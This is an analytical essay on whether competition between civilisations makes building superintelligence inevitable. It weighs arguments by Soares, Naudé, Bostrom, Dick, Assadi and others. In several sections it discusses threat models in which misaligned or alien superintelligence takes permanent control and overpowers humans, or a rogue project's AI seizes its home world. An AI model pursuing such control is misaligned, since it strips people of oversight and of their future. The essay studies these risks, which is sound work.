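# Does competition between civilisations make superintelligence inevitable?

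## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Suppose one civilisation could build such a mind but chooses not to, while another elsewhere goes ahead. Some writers on the long-term future conclude that the civilisation that refused will eventually build superintelligence too, or lose control of its future to someone who did. Others think a civilisation can hold back and survive. "Civilisation" here mainly means a society that arose around its own star. Nobody has observed any but our own, so the debate relies more on astronomy, game theory and philosophy than on actual cases. Rival states on Earth are the only comparable competitors that anyone can study.

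### Terms

The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second meaning in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the definition of AI already in the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That includes spam filters, so superintelligence in this sense has existed for decades, and no argument about competition is needed to show that it would be developed.

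An abstaining civilisation has the means to build superintelligence in the stronger sense, or could acquire them, but does not build it. Abstaining differs from waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and asks what timing would be best for people alive today. A civilisation that waits two centuries for safer methods and then builds superintelligence has not abstained. To an observer in another galaxy, its history would look much the same as that of a civilisation that hurried.

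Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers would want on reflection. A misaligned AI pursues something else, and may destroy or outlast its makers. An interstellar rival could therefore be a civilisation served by a superintelligence, or a superintelligence whose makers are long dead. Even if humans aligned their own AI, either rival could still be dangerous. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, points out that humans have no obvious way to align an alien machine's interests with their own.

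Technological maturity is the state of having nearly every capability that physics allows. A civilisation that reached maturity a billion years ago has no technical advantage over one that reached it last week, though it may hold far more territory. Whether a civilisation could reach maturity without superintelligence is an open question.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart as examples. Abstaining from building superintelligence works only if every laboratory abstains, and a singleton could stop one that didn't. However, Bostrom's definition also covers threats from outside, so a world government with no rivals on Earth would still not count as a singleton if alien civilisations were within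 reach.

An expanding civilisation spreads through space and takes over the resources it reaches. A quiet civilisation stays small or hard to see and does not take over large regions. The usual source for this contrast is *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). It calls aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they don't meet all three conditions. The paper's mathematical model covers a simplified kind of loud civilisation, called "grabby". Grabby civilisations all expand at the same speed and die out only when another grabby civilisation displaces them.

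A civilisation can spread widely without being visible from afar. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines a civilisation that sends ten-kilogram probes to thousands of nearby stars and lets each build two or three more from local material, under strict control. It would be present across a large part of the galaxy, and astronomers on Earth might never notice. The newcomers matter to an abstaining civilisation if they take what it needs, which a hard-to-detect civilisation could do as well as a conspicuous one.

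The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilisations although the universe is old and large. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, and Naudé mentions more than seventy-five proposed answers. The question is hard to dismiss because, by Ivliev's arithmetic, a probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light crosses the disc of our galaxy in about ten million years. That is roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age, so anyone who wanted to come here has had time to. Perhaps nobody is out there, nobody expands, expansion is hard to see, or the expanders started too far away to have arrived. The first two possibilities pose no threat to an abstaining civilisation, but the last two might.

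### Three claims in one word

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that someone somewhere will build it. The compulsion claim is that competition will drive a given civilisation, such as ours, to build it. The loss claim is that a civilisation that does not build it will lose its future.

An example shows how the three claims differ. Civilisation A abstains from building a superintelligence. Civilisation B, a thousand light-years away, builds one, uses it to run its own planet and never leaves. The existence claim is true, but the loss and compulsion claims are false of A, which carries on undisturbed. If B's machines instead spread, reach A and take its star, the loss claim becomes true, but the compulsion claim is still false because A abstained to the end. In a third case, B never arose, but A's leaders built a superintelligence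 because they feared a rival like B. The compulsion claim is then true, and the loss claim is false because A would have come to no harm by abstaining.

Loss does not even imply existence, because an older neighbour with greater numbers and a long head start, but no superintelligence, might overrun a civilisation that a superintelligence would have saved. The only inference that holds is from compulsion to existence, because a civilisation that competition has driven to build superintelligence has built it.

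In disputes about rival states, too, one can accept that a country will feel bound to keep up and still doubt that falling behind would ruin it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees, but finds the further claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a marginal advantage in models is supposed to turn into military domination.

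The easiest mistake is to treat a claim about some civilisations as a claim about each of them. Ivliev holds that once a civilisation has industry in space that AI can run and extend, interstellar expansion is too useful and takes too few resources for all civilisations to refuse. Strictly, this means only that at least one will accept. The difference between the two claims can be very large. If a thousand civilisations each had an independent one-per-cent chance of building superintelligence, the probability that at least one would build it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or above 99.99 per cent, even though any particular civilisation would have a 99 per cent chance of not building it.

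That sum depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If every species clever enough to build superintelligence also learned in time that it should not, a thousand civilisations would be no more likely than a single civilisation to produce it.

In Hanson and colleagues' model, the gap between "some" and "each" may be very wide. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, yet the chance that any one quiet civilisation turns grabby could be tiny. It would have to be below about one in ten thousand for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, if such civilisations last a million years on average. They also say that our own descendants may not become grabby, and that this might be desirable. Their model is about expansion, but the same logic applies to superintelligence, since many civilisations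 could build it while any one of them remained free not to.

### The competition argument

The case that competition makes superintelligence inevitable has six premises when one writes it out in full.

1. Other civilisations exist within reach of the abstaining one.
2. Some of them build superintelligence.
3. Those civilisations, or their machines, expand.
4. An abstaining civilisation cannot resist them.
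5. The result is bad for the abstaining civilisation.
6. Civilisations foresee this and act on it, by building superintelligence themselves.

The existence claim depends on very little of this. It requires a builder, who may live on Earth or in a galaxy that no ship from here could ever reach. Naudé supports the claim with the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place in the universe is not special. If AI development on Earth ends in a machine that spreads through the galaxy, we should expect the same elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it cannot show that humans must build superintelligence, because it assumes that they will. If humans turned out to be able to refuse, the same principle would suggest that others can refuse too.

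The version of the loss claim in which rivals cause the loss needs all of premises 1 to 5. Naudé accepts a version of it, warning that humanity without human-level AI may eventually be driven extinct by an extraterrestrial AI. The more premises an argument like this needs, the weaker it gets. If each of the five had a probability of 80 per cent, given the ones before it, the probability that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and someone who is nearly certain of every premise will get a much higher result.

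Several of the steps also have implications that are easy to miss. "Within reach" excludes most of the universe, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything launched now to catch them. "Cannot resist" has to cover hiding and deterrence as well as fighting. Whether the result is bad depends on what the newcomers want, since they might take every star they can reach except the inhabited ones.

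The compulsion claim has a different footing. It depends on premise 6, and premise 6 works through what civilisations believe about the first five, whether or not those are true. A civilisation alone in the universe could build superintelligence out of fear of neighbours it does not have. One with dangerous neighbours could abstain in perfect ignorance of them. Even a civilisation that sees the danger must still be able to act as one, and must decide that building is the right answer to it. There are other answers. Naudé himself recommends speeding up AI and, in the same few pages, suggests that keeping radio silence may be wise. (Competition might also favour builders over abstainers without anyone foreseeing anything, as natural selection does; that would be a separate argument, and it has no use for premise 6.)

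Talk of inevitability can help bring about what it predicts, because people act on what they believe. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes inevitability as a narrative promoted by technology "prophets", who also claim that only they can keep humanity safe from what they make. The speakers' interests do not make the claim of inevitability false, but they are a reason to ask which of the three claims a speaker has defended, since evidence that somebody will build superintelligence is easily passed off as evidence that everybody has to.

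### Competition on a planet and between stars

States that share a planet can watch each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND that urges the United States to build tools for verifying agreements and for understanding AI systems at home and abroad, including the computing power behind them. These tools still have to be built, so states' view of each other's AI systems is imperfect, but the size of data centres makes them easier to find.

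States can also threaten and bargain quickly. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so the agreement may turn out to have little substance. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence at all. According to the summary *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong*, he thinks gradual progress will make the danger visible, because people will be able to see it in what existing systems already do, whereas today they have to extrapolate.

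Distance removes nearly all of this. A message to a star a hundred light-years away takes a century to arrive, and the reply takes another. A probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light needs ten thousand years for the same trip. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about two and a half million light-years away, so one question and its answer would take five million years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we will first meet a grabby civilisation roughly 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Anyone observing such a rival from afar would see it as it was when the light left, and could learn of a broken promise only long after the breach was over.

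Cosmic competition therefore does not fit the model of an arms race well. In an arms race, each side speeds up because it sees the other speeding up, and either can slow down in the hope that the other will follow. Civilisations in other galaxies cannot respond to Earth speeding up or slowing down on any timescale a government could plan for. A civilisation that abstains faces something more like a hazard of unknown size and date, which it can prepare for but cannot avert by negotiating.

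No higher authority can intervene between the civilisations. Rival states could in principle end their contest by forming a singleton, but an agency spanning many galaxies would need millions of years to deliver an order. Bostrom allows that a singleton could also form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, because those cultures and their common values would together count as one agency. In principle, this could happen among civilisations that had never communicated.

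## The argument that a civilisation without superintelligence would be overpowered

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. He also thinks that giving it up for good would be a catastrophe, partly because of competition. In a 2022 essay, which Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft and their conversations, Soares guesses, at odds of four to one, that a humanity that could never build superintelligence would eventually lose control of its future to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. Naudé reached much the same conclusion from economics and game theory in February 2023, but he suggests that humanity speed up, while Soares wants it to slow down.

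### Four to one

Odds of four to one amount to a probability of four fifths. Soares adds what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the AIs that replace them overrun others as often as surviving species do, the two guesses give this split:

| Who ends up in control | Calculation | Result | Soares's rounded figure |
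|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved aliens | 4/5 × 2/3 | 53% | 50% |
| Misaligned AI that aliens built | 4/5 × 1/3 | 27% | 30% |
| Humans | 1/5 | 20% | 20% |

The rounding does no harm because the inputs are so imprecise. Soares warns that his probabilities are off the cuff, aren't based on a quantitative model, and might change if he thought about them for a few more minutes. He publishes them because even an unstable number is more informative than the word "likely".

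The four-to-one figure combines two questions, whether anyone will come and whether humans could resist them if they did. Soares thinks that humans without superintelligence would "inevitably" be overpowered. Taken literally, this means nearly all of his uncertainty is about whether anyone will come, and the remaining 20 per cent covers both the chance that no one does and the chance that visitors leave humans in charge. Someone who agreed with him about the visitors but thought humans had an even chance of resisting them would put the risk at about 40 per cent. He expects visitors because humans seem to have appeared early in the universe's history, which would make sense if expanding civilisations later leave no room for new ones.

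*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates that, of the space humans could reach before anyone else claimed it, other civilisations would eventually reach about 70 per cent, and the other 30 per cent would stay empty if humans never came. The calculation uses the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. The 70 per cent is a share of space, so its closeness to Soares's 80 per cent probability of losing control means little. The estimate suggests that an unclaimed region will probably not stay unclaimed, but it has no bearing on whether the people already living in a region could defend it.

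Soares expects humans to lose the "universe-shard", the part of the universe they could reach before running into the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of another advanced civilisation. Humans could lose control of this region without dying. If aliens took every other galaxy and kept the solar system as a nature reserve, the outcome would still belong in the 80 per cent, because human wishes would matter only as far as the aliens cared about them.

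In the comments under the essay, one commenter asked whose idea of value the scenarios were using. Someone replied that readers should use their own, and added that the universe holds far more than anyone would need to give everybody now alive the best possible life. The reply was defending the pooling of all human wishes, but it also weakens some of the case for alarm. People alive today could lose almost the whole universe-shard and hardly notice, provided the newcomers left them a small part of it. Most of the loss that Soares fears would fall on people who would otherwise have lived later.

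He also does not assume that conquerors would make the future worthless. The essay combines the 50/30/20 split with guesses about what each possible ruler would do with the region. The most likely outcome, at about 42 per cent, is a region with little or no conscious experience. But there is about a 39 per cent chance of a future at least as good as one full of people who live like a fairly happy person of 2022, and some of that chance comes from the cases in which humans stay in charge. Another commenter complained that asking about misaligned AI was circular, since such an AI is bad by definition. The answer was that "misaligned" means only that the AI took permanent control and did something other than exactly what its makers wanted, which could be close to their wishes or nothing like them.

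### Why a gap in intelligence might be decisive

Soares argues for "inevitably" by comparing human minds with a superintelligent one. Humans can keep fewer than ten items in working memory, and he asks how they could match a mind that attends to millions of complex thoughts at once and to the relations among them. He regards intelligence as a universal problem-solver, so a more intelligent mind can quickly find a solution that a lesser mind would never find.

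The problems in a contest between civilisations include propulsion, industry, weapons, defences and predicting what the other side will do. A civilisation with superintelligence solves these up to the limits set by physics, and so reaches technological maturity, where it has every capability that physics allows. A civilisation without superintelligence stops short of those limits, and would face such a rival with only the capabilities that human-level minds happened to find.

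The argument is plausible if the civilisations meet soon, but weaker if they meet hundreds of millions or even billions of years from now, as Soares expects. He concedes elsewhere in the essay that minds like ours could probably do a decent amount of a superintelligence's work "the long way", if an absurdly large number of them collaborated well and were willing to go very slowly. He is talking about making the future good in the absence of hostile aliens, but it is hard to see why the concession would apply only there. If humans needed a million years to discover what a superintelligence could discover in ten, they would still finish long before the aliens arrived, as long as their civilisation lasted.

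To keep "inevitably", then, Soares needs an advantage that a civilisation without superintelligence couldn't gain by taking more time. Perhaps some technologies are beyond human-level minds however long they try, though nobody can name one, since our own minds are human-level. A better candidate is speed. A civilisation that had spent ten thousand years designing a shield would still have to respond quickly when an enemy got round it. Even with equally mature equipment, slow thinkers may be a poor match for a mind that plans faster and deceives better. Nobody knows how much that would matter across interstellar distances, with the defender at home and the attacker at the end of a very long supply line.

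Soares's four-to-one odds also assume a humanity that develops neither advanced AI nor any radical means of raising its own intelligence, which is more handicapped than the one most advocates of abstaining have in mind. A civilisation could refuse the first and pursue the second. In online discussions of such arguments, some people recommend quickly banning the development of human-level AI and then making humans more capable. One participant, who favours a widely distributed human effort, suspected that there might be obstacles only a superintelligence could overcome. The only example offered, tentatively, was the spread of destructive weapons, which perhaps only a singleton that grew out of superintelligence could contain. Soares remarks that a future without superintelligence would turn out very differently depending on how much enhancement it allowed.

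### Why equals would trade

Soares expects no significant violence between spacefaring aliens and humans who have an aligned superintelligence, and he expects neither side to refuse to trade, whatever their ultimate goals. He expects both to have reached the same technological ceiling by the time they meet. He doubts that anyone at that level could destroy a civilisation of many galaxies using few resources, and a long war would use up the resources that both sides were fighting over.

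Equality matters because a civilisation has little selfish reason to share with a much weaker rival. Suppose two equally strong civilisations want the same 100 galaxies. The winner of a war would take them all, but fighting would destroy the equivalent of 10 galaxies' worth of each side's resources. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If one side were instead certain to win with losses of 1, it could expect 99 from war and would have no selfish reason to leave the other more than 1. In general, a side that would win with probability *p* and suffer losses of *c* can expect 100*p* − *c* from war and will accept no less in a treaty, which leaves its opponent at most 100(1 − *p*) + *c*.

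The model uses invented numbers and leaves out a good deal, including bluffing. But it shows that a weak civilisation could lose nearly everything without a fight, because its bargaining power depends only on the resources the other side would need to conquer it. Deterrence therefore offers an abstaining civilisation some hope. Even if it couldn't win a war, it would only need to make conquest take more resources than its territory is worth.

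Soares anticipates the objection that humans often fight even when they could foresee that it would leave them worse off, and that aliens may be no wiser. He answers that methods for finding and securing mutually beneficial deals are a kind of technology, which ambitious civilisations will discover for the same reason they discover other useful things. But he is predicting inventions that don't exist, and he doesn't explain how two civilisations whose messages take a million years to arrive would come to trust promises they could hardly check.

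Soares forecasts that aliens would trade with humans who had superintelligence and conquer humans who lacked it, and kindness plays little part in either forecast. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly. He thinks concern for outsiders may depend on accidents of evolution, such as whether a species' ancestors had to rely on more than close kin. He imagines intelligent ants who long to lay eggs in human corpses and refrain only because a treaty backed by force prevents them. If the humans lacked superintelligence, the same ants would have no reason to refrain.

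Another of his examples is harder to reconcile with "inevitably". He describes a gentle species that hasn't reached technological maturity, living inside the ants' territory, and says that humans with superintelligence should bargain with the ants for its rights. If humans would do this for a species that could offer them nothing, another civilisation might do the same for humans who had abstained from superintelligence. Their survival would depend on how many powerful civilisations had such scruples and whether any of those were nearby.

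### Naudé and the colonisation imperative

Naudé focuses more on why other civilisations would come than on what would happen at a meeting. His "galactic colonization imperative" is the idea that any one planet has finite resources, so a civilisation that wants its economy to keep growing will eventually have to expand beyond it. He names three forces that would push it outwards.

One reason to expand is natural selection, which may favour civilisations that do. Another is moral. He cites Bostrom's calculation that every century of delay in colonising our local supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters to which the Milky Way belongs, loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. That would be a reason to expand even in a universe with no other civilisations, but only for a civilisation that considers it a loss when people who could have existed never do.

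The remaining force is self-defence, for which he relies on Miller and Felton (2017). They warn that a civilisation that doesn't colonise its neighbourhood may lose valuable resources to others, who may eventually overpower it. Even a peaceful species with no wish to leave its own star should realise that evolution could easily produce an imperialistic or "xenocidal" race on a distant planet, so colonising the neighbourhood might be prudent. They add that at least a few aliens would probably want to interfere with other intelligent species, to help them, harm them or convert them to an ideology or religion.

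On Miller and Felton's reasoning, a civilisation has a motive to expand if it merely believes that an aggressor could exist, and its expansion gives any neighbour who notices it a motive as well. Even in a universe of peaceful species, all of them might end up colonising out of caution. Of the three forces, this comes closest to compulsion, but it compels only expansion. An abstaining civilisation could follow Miller and Felton's advice in full, filling the surrounding stars with settlements or simple probes, and still not build a superintelligence. The argument leads to superintelligence only if nobody can hold territory without it, which is again Soares's claim about the gap in ability.

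Naudé comes closest to supplying the missing step when he describes who the visitors would be. He argues that an AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent very quickly, and he cites an estimate that it would become a singleton within forty years of that point. Perhaps millions of years later, it would begin to spread through its galaxy. Some civilisations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years, so the period in which a species has technology but no superintelligence would be a brief part of its history. Any civilisation we meet is therefore likely to have passed through it. The inference leaves out the civilisations in dispute, those that choose to remain without superintelligence, but it is reasonable for those that travel.

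Expansion may be unwise even as self-defence. Naudé himself cites a warning from Baum and colleagues (2011) that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, in case a stronger one attacks before we can become a threat. He also cites Sandberg (2018), who concludes that in a race for space the side with more resources completely pre-empts the other. A civilisation might therefore do best to build up its resources at home and launch late.

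Some civilisations may never be able to afford to expand. Hickman (1999) calculates that making Mars habitable might take 700 years, and that repaying the loans would require land sales of more than 10²⁴ dollars. Compound interest makes any project with such distant returns extremely expensive, although a civilisation that did not mind waiting could ignore it. Dutil and Dumas (2007) suggest that most civilisations suffer an economic collapse before they can colonise anything. These obstacles limit how many civilisations will expand, but they don't protect an abstaining civilisation that has even one expanding neighbour.

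A more serious doubt concerns motives. Naudé acknowledges that he may be attributing human drives to minds with a different history. Gale and colleagues (2020) argue that a superintelligence has not been through the evolutionary pressures that led animals to treat others as threats or food, so it might prefer to collaborate with its peers or avoid them. Lampton (2013) thinks that advanced civilisations may explore by remote sensing and make whatever they need from local materials, rather than travel for goods as Europeans once sailed to China for tea. Even if most advanced civilisations are like this, a single expanding one close enough to arrive would still be a threat.

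Naudé presents all this as a thought experiment and says that its hypotheses may be wrong. Three months earlier, in a paper on economics and the far future, Naudé concluded that a singularity and existential risk from AI were "still science fiction". In the later paper, Naudé describes the same ideas as the best current speculation, so it would be a mistake to read its policy advice as a long-held conviction.

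### Whether to hurry

That advice has three parts. Humanity may be wise to accelerate AI and move faster towards a "post-human" civilisation led by AI, because it may need AI to detect and resist aliens. It should keep its economy growing until it can afford both AI and expansion into the galaxy. It should also put more work into the Fermi question, to learn how great the danger is. On this view, holding back AI or shrinking the economy raises the risk to humanity. *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), an opinion article in Daily Maverick, makes a similar case against the wave of concern that followed a March 2023 open letter on the dangers of AI, signed by more than 33,000 people. It warns that halting AI may leave humanity defenceless against an extraterrestrial AI.

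Naudé warns in a footnote that an alien AI may drive humanity extinct if humanity has no human-level AI of its own, and adds that with such AI there is at least a small probability of survival. This is an argument against renouncing AI altogether, but by itself it gives no reason to hurry. A civilisation that spent a thousand years on safety first would still have AI when visitors arrived in 500 million years.

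In the 2022 essay, Soares opposes renouncing superintelligence permanently but supports delaying it until people know how to align it. He considers it easier to aim an early system at the single task of stopping dangerous AI from spreading than to align an AI with open-ended goals. Solving the easier problem would give humanity as long as it needed to solve the harder one. He points out that if aliens are 500 million light-years away, human extinction would waste the stars within roughly that distance. The farther away the rivals are, the less humanity loses by waiting and the more it loses through a failed attempt.

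Delaying superintelligence reduces the chance that it turns out misaligned, but adds some chance that rivals arrive while humanity is still unprepared. If both disasters are equally bad, hurrying makes sense only when the added risk is larger than the reduction. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If, for illustration, the arrival is equally likely at any moment in the next billion years, the chance that it falls within a given century is one in ten million. A century of delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of misalignment by more than one in ten million.

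He can therefore recommend haste because of aliens only if he also assumes that rivals might arrive within the decades or centuries that careful work would take, and that an AI built in a rush would be able to stop them. The dark forest argument, which he also accepts as a source of danger, could support the first assumption, since civilisations in hiding might be much closer than those in the 500-million-year estimate. But it makes the second harder to believe. Against a neighbour with a head start of 100 million years, a century gained by rushing closes one millionth of the gap. And if hidden neighbours attack to forestall a sudden leap in a rival's technology, a crash programme to build superintelligence could provoke an attack.

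A better premise for Naudé's purpose is that a civilisation which stops may be unable to start again, regardless of when aliens arrive. He suggests that economies with shrinking populations may need AI to keep growing, and he compares a civilisation that falls short of the technology for space travel to Easter Island, whose people could no longer build ocean-going canoes. If a pause led to such a decline, delay would become renunciation without anyone having chosen it, and Soares would have reason to oppose the delay too. But a pause in building the most powerful AI systems would not restrict most other technology, and Naudé gives no evidence that it would permanently ruin an economy.

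Soares has since concentrated on the danger of building superintelligence too early. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of his institute. They argue that by default humans will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In a podcast interview about the book, the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, Soares calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Both positions are consistent with his four-to-one odds, because a ban could be temporary.

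Soares's delay would presumably end when somebody solved alignment. If nobody ever did, it would last as long as renunciation and carry the same risk of conquest. By his own guesses, waiting would still be better, because a misaligned superintelligence would end human control of the future almost at once. A humanity that never built one could expect hundreds of millions of years before any aliens arrived, and would then have a one in five chance of keeping its future.

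## The argument that selection produces superintelligence whatever a civilisation decides

Soares and Naudé disagree about whether to hurry, but both assume that a civilisation can take their advice. Another view is that the advice makes little difference, because those who have superintelligence will outlast or outgrow those who don't. On this view, superintelligence will appear even if nobody chooses it on behalf of a whole species.

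Farming is the main historical model in Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than hunter-gatherers. But they got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming. In reply to the writer Jared Diamond, who called the change the worst mistake in human history, Assadi argues that nobody chose it and so it wasn't a mistake.

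Selection among a civilisation's laboratories, companies and states could produce a superintelligence that most of its members didn't want. Selection among civilisations could also leave most of the universe to those that have superintelligence.

### Whether every possible improvement arrives

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) proposes an "intelligence principle", which holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural evolution. He draws an analogy with biological evolution, in which larger brains allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other hominid species. He concludes that any society that could raise its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". He expects AI to matter more than genetic engineering, because the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can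 achieve.

Those last words allow for a society that refuses AI. Such a society is in peril only if it has a rival, and the rival Dick mentions is AI itself. On a planet where nobody built AI, refusing it would not put a society in that peril.

Dick nevertheless forecasts that a civilisation which survives more than a thousand years into its computer age will almost certainly become "postbiological", with machines as its main form of intelligence. He compares that thousand years with the billion years for which civilisations may have existed, and infers that only one in a million is still biological. This estimate assumes that almost no civilisation abstains permanently. If one in a hundred did, and lasted as long as the others, at least one in a hundred would be biological, which is ten thousand times his figure. He admits that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted even for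 Earth, so he is extrapolating from current trends. He also grants that other forecasters may underestimate moral resistance to replacing our species. He thinks this resistance may fade as the intelligence principle takes effect, but that presupposes the principle is true.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to evolution. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because someone may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route require very little effort.

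Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that nobody ever develops, even though other research continues. An abstaining civilisation is trying to bring about the second case, so the conjecture can't be used to prove that it will fail. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it. But by his reasoning, a ban becomes harder to maintain if the rest of science continues. Every advance in computing or brain research makes the banned technology easier to develop, so a ban that works today may be too weak in a century. The civilisation could avoid this by ending all research, but it would lose everything else that research would have brought.

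Someone must still want to take the step, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains why someone would in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He argues that military and economic competition forces us to take up the options that technology creates, in reply to critics of technological determinism (the idea that technology drives social change), who say that technology only creates the options. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

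Dafoe's mechanism works only if the technology benefits whoever adopts it and the adopter can reach the others. A state destroyed by its own misaligned AI would have gained nothing, although a superintelligence would still exist. The advantage might also be small if extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. And competition can be slow to eliminate those who make disadvantageous choices. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that such choices survive because rapid technological change alters what counts as an advantage before competition has had time to eliminate those who lack it. If technology stopped advancing, competition would have that time. This makes a stagnation scenario harder to sustain, because a civilisation might have to resist the same temptation to build superintelligence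 for millions of years.

### One small group

Even a civilisation that firmly opposed a technology might be unable to restrain all its members. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, make this argument about sending self-replicating probes to other galaxies:

1. Those who expect advanced aliens to stay at home assume that everyone able to expand, and everyone able to prevent expansion, shares the same wish to avoid it.
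2. Real populations are more varied. Some humans already want to settle space for ethical or religious reasons, or out of enthusiasm. Others would leave to escape persecution or the police.
3. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, the project comes within reach of smaller groups. If each probe carries a replicator of 30 grams, about six hours of the sun's output could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. (With 500-ton replicators it could take 11,400 years of output.)
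4. A group that wants only to escape needs just a few probes. If they are fast enough, the expansion of the universe will prevent any pursuer from catching them.
5. A majority that wants to stop every such group must therefore get there first, by stationing "police probes" across most of the universe. It has then expanded in order to prevent expansion.

Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilisation in full control of its members might still expand in self-defence, much as Miller and Felton argue.

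Much of this also applies to superintelligence. People who want wealth, power or a cure for ageing have reasons to build it even if most of their neighbours are afraid of it. Its cost is less certain to fall. A group that launches a probe can use machines its civilisation already makes for other purposes, while a group that builds a superintelligence has to complete research that everyone else has given up. General progress would help that group, as Bostrom's conjecture implies, but perhaps not enough.

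A laboratory is also easier to stop than a probe, because it stays where inspectors can find it, while a probe is soon beyond pursuit. But a single failure could matter far more, because an unauthorised superintelligence might take control of its home world, which an unauthorised probe would leave much as it was. A government might therefore lose control to one such project even after stopping 999 others.

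The two cases can also combine, because dissidents could leave first and build a superintelligence later, outside their old government's control. An abstaining civilisation that allows emigration could send police probes after them, and these might not need to be superintelligent. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators require enough AI to build machines from local materials, and they think police probes with the right backups could remain in place indefinitely. But if the majority decided that only a superintelligence could do the policing, it would end up building one despite its own ban.

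Whether some group must succeed eventually depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a successful attempt is the same every year, *p*, the probability that nobody has succeeded after *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. When *p* is one in a million, this is 37 per cent after a million years and about 0.005 per cent after ten million. But if the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the civilisation lasts. Cheaper technology raises the yearly risk and better policing lowers it, and the splinter-group argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

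### What could stop the competition

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition that people set up on purpose, as in a well-regulated market, doesn't make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that fully satisfies nobody. But the definition would fit well if rival states built a superintelligence because each expected the others to, even though nearly everyone opposed it. Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.

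A world government could ban a practice however great its competitive advantage. States might create one voluntarily, but today's international bodies can't compel anyone by force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can do little more than withhold help with civilian nuclear power. One state might instead conquer the others if its economy suddenly pulled ahead, but several economies might accelerate together, and nuclear weapons allow a poor country to hold off a rich one. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can still support life.

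Without a world government, strong coordination between states might be enough. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder because they hide their strength from each other and can't bind themselves to a promise. If two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they might give it 60 per cent of the disputed territory. But the extra territory would make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

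The two sides might build machines together to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust the other's engineering. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to hide a cheat in software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless, but it let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

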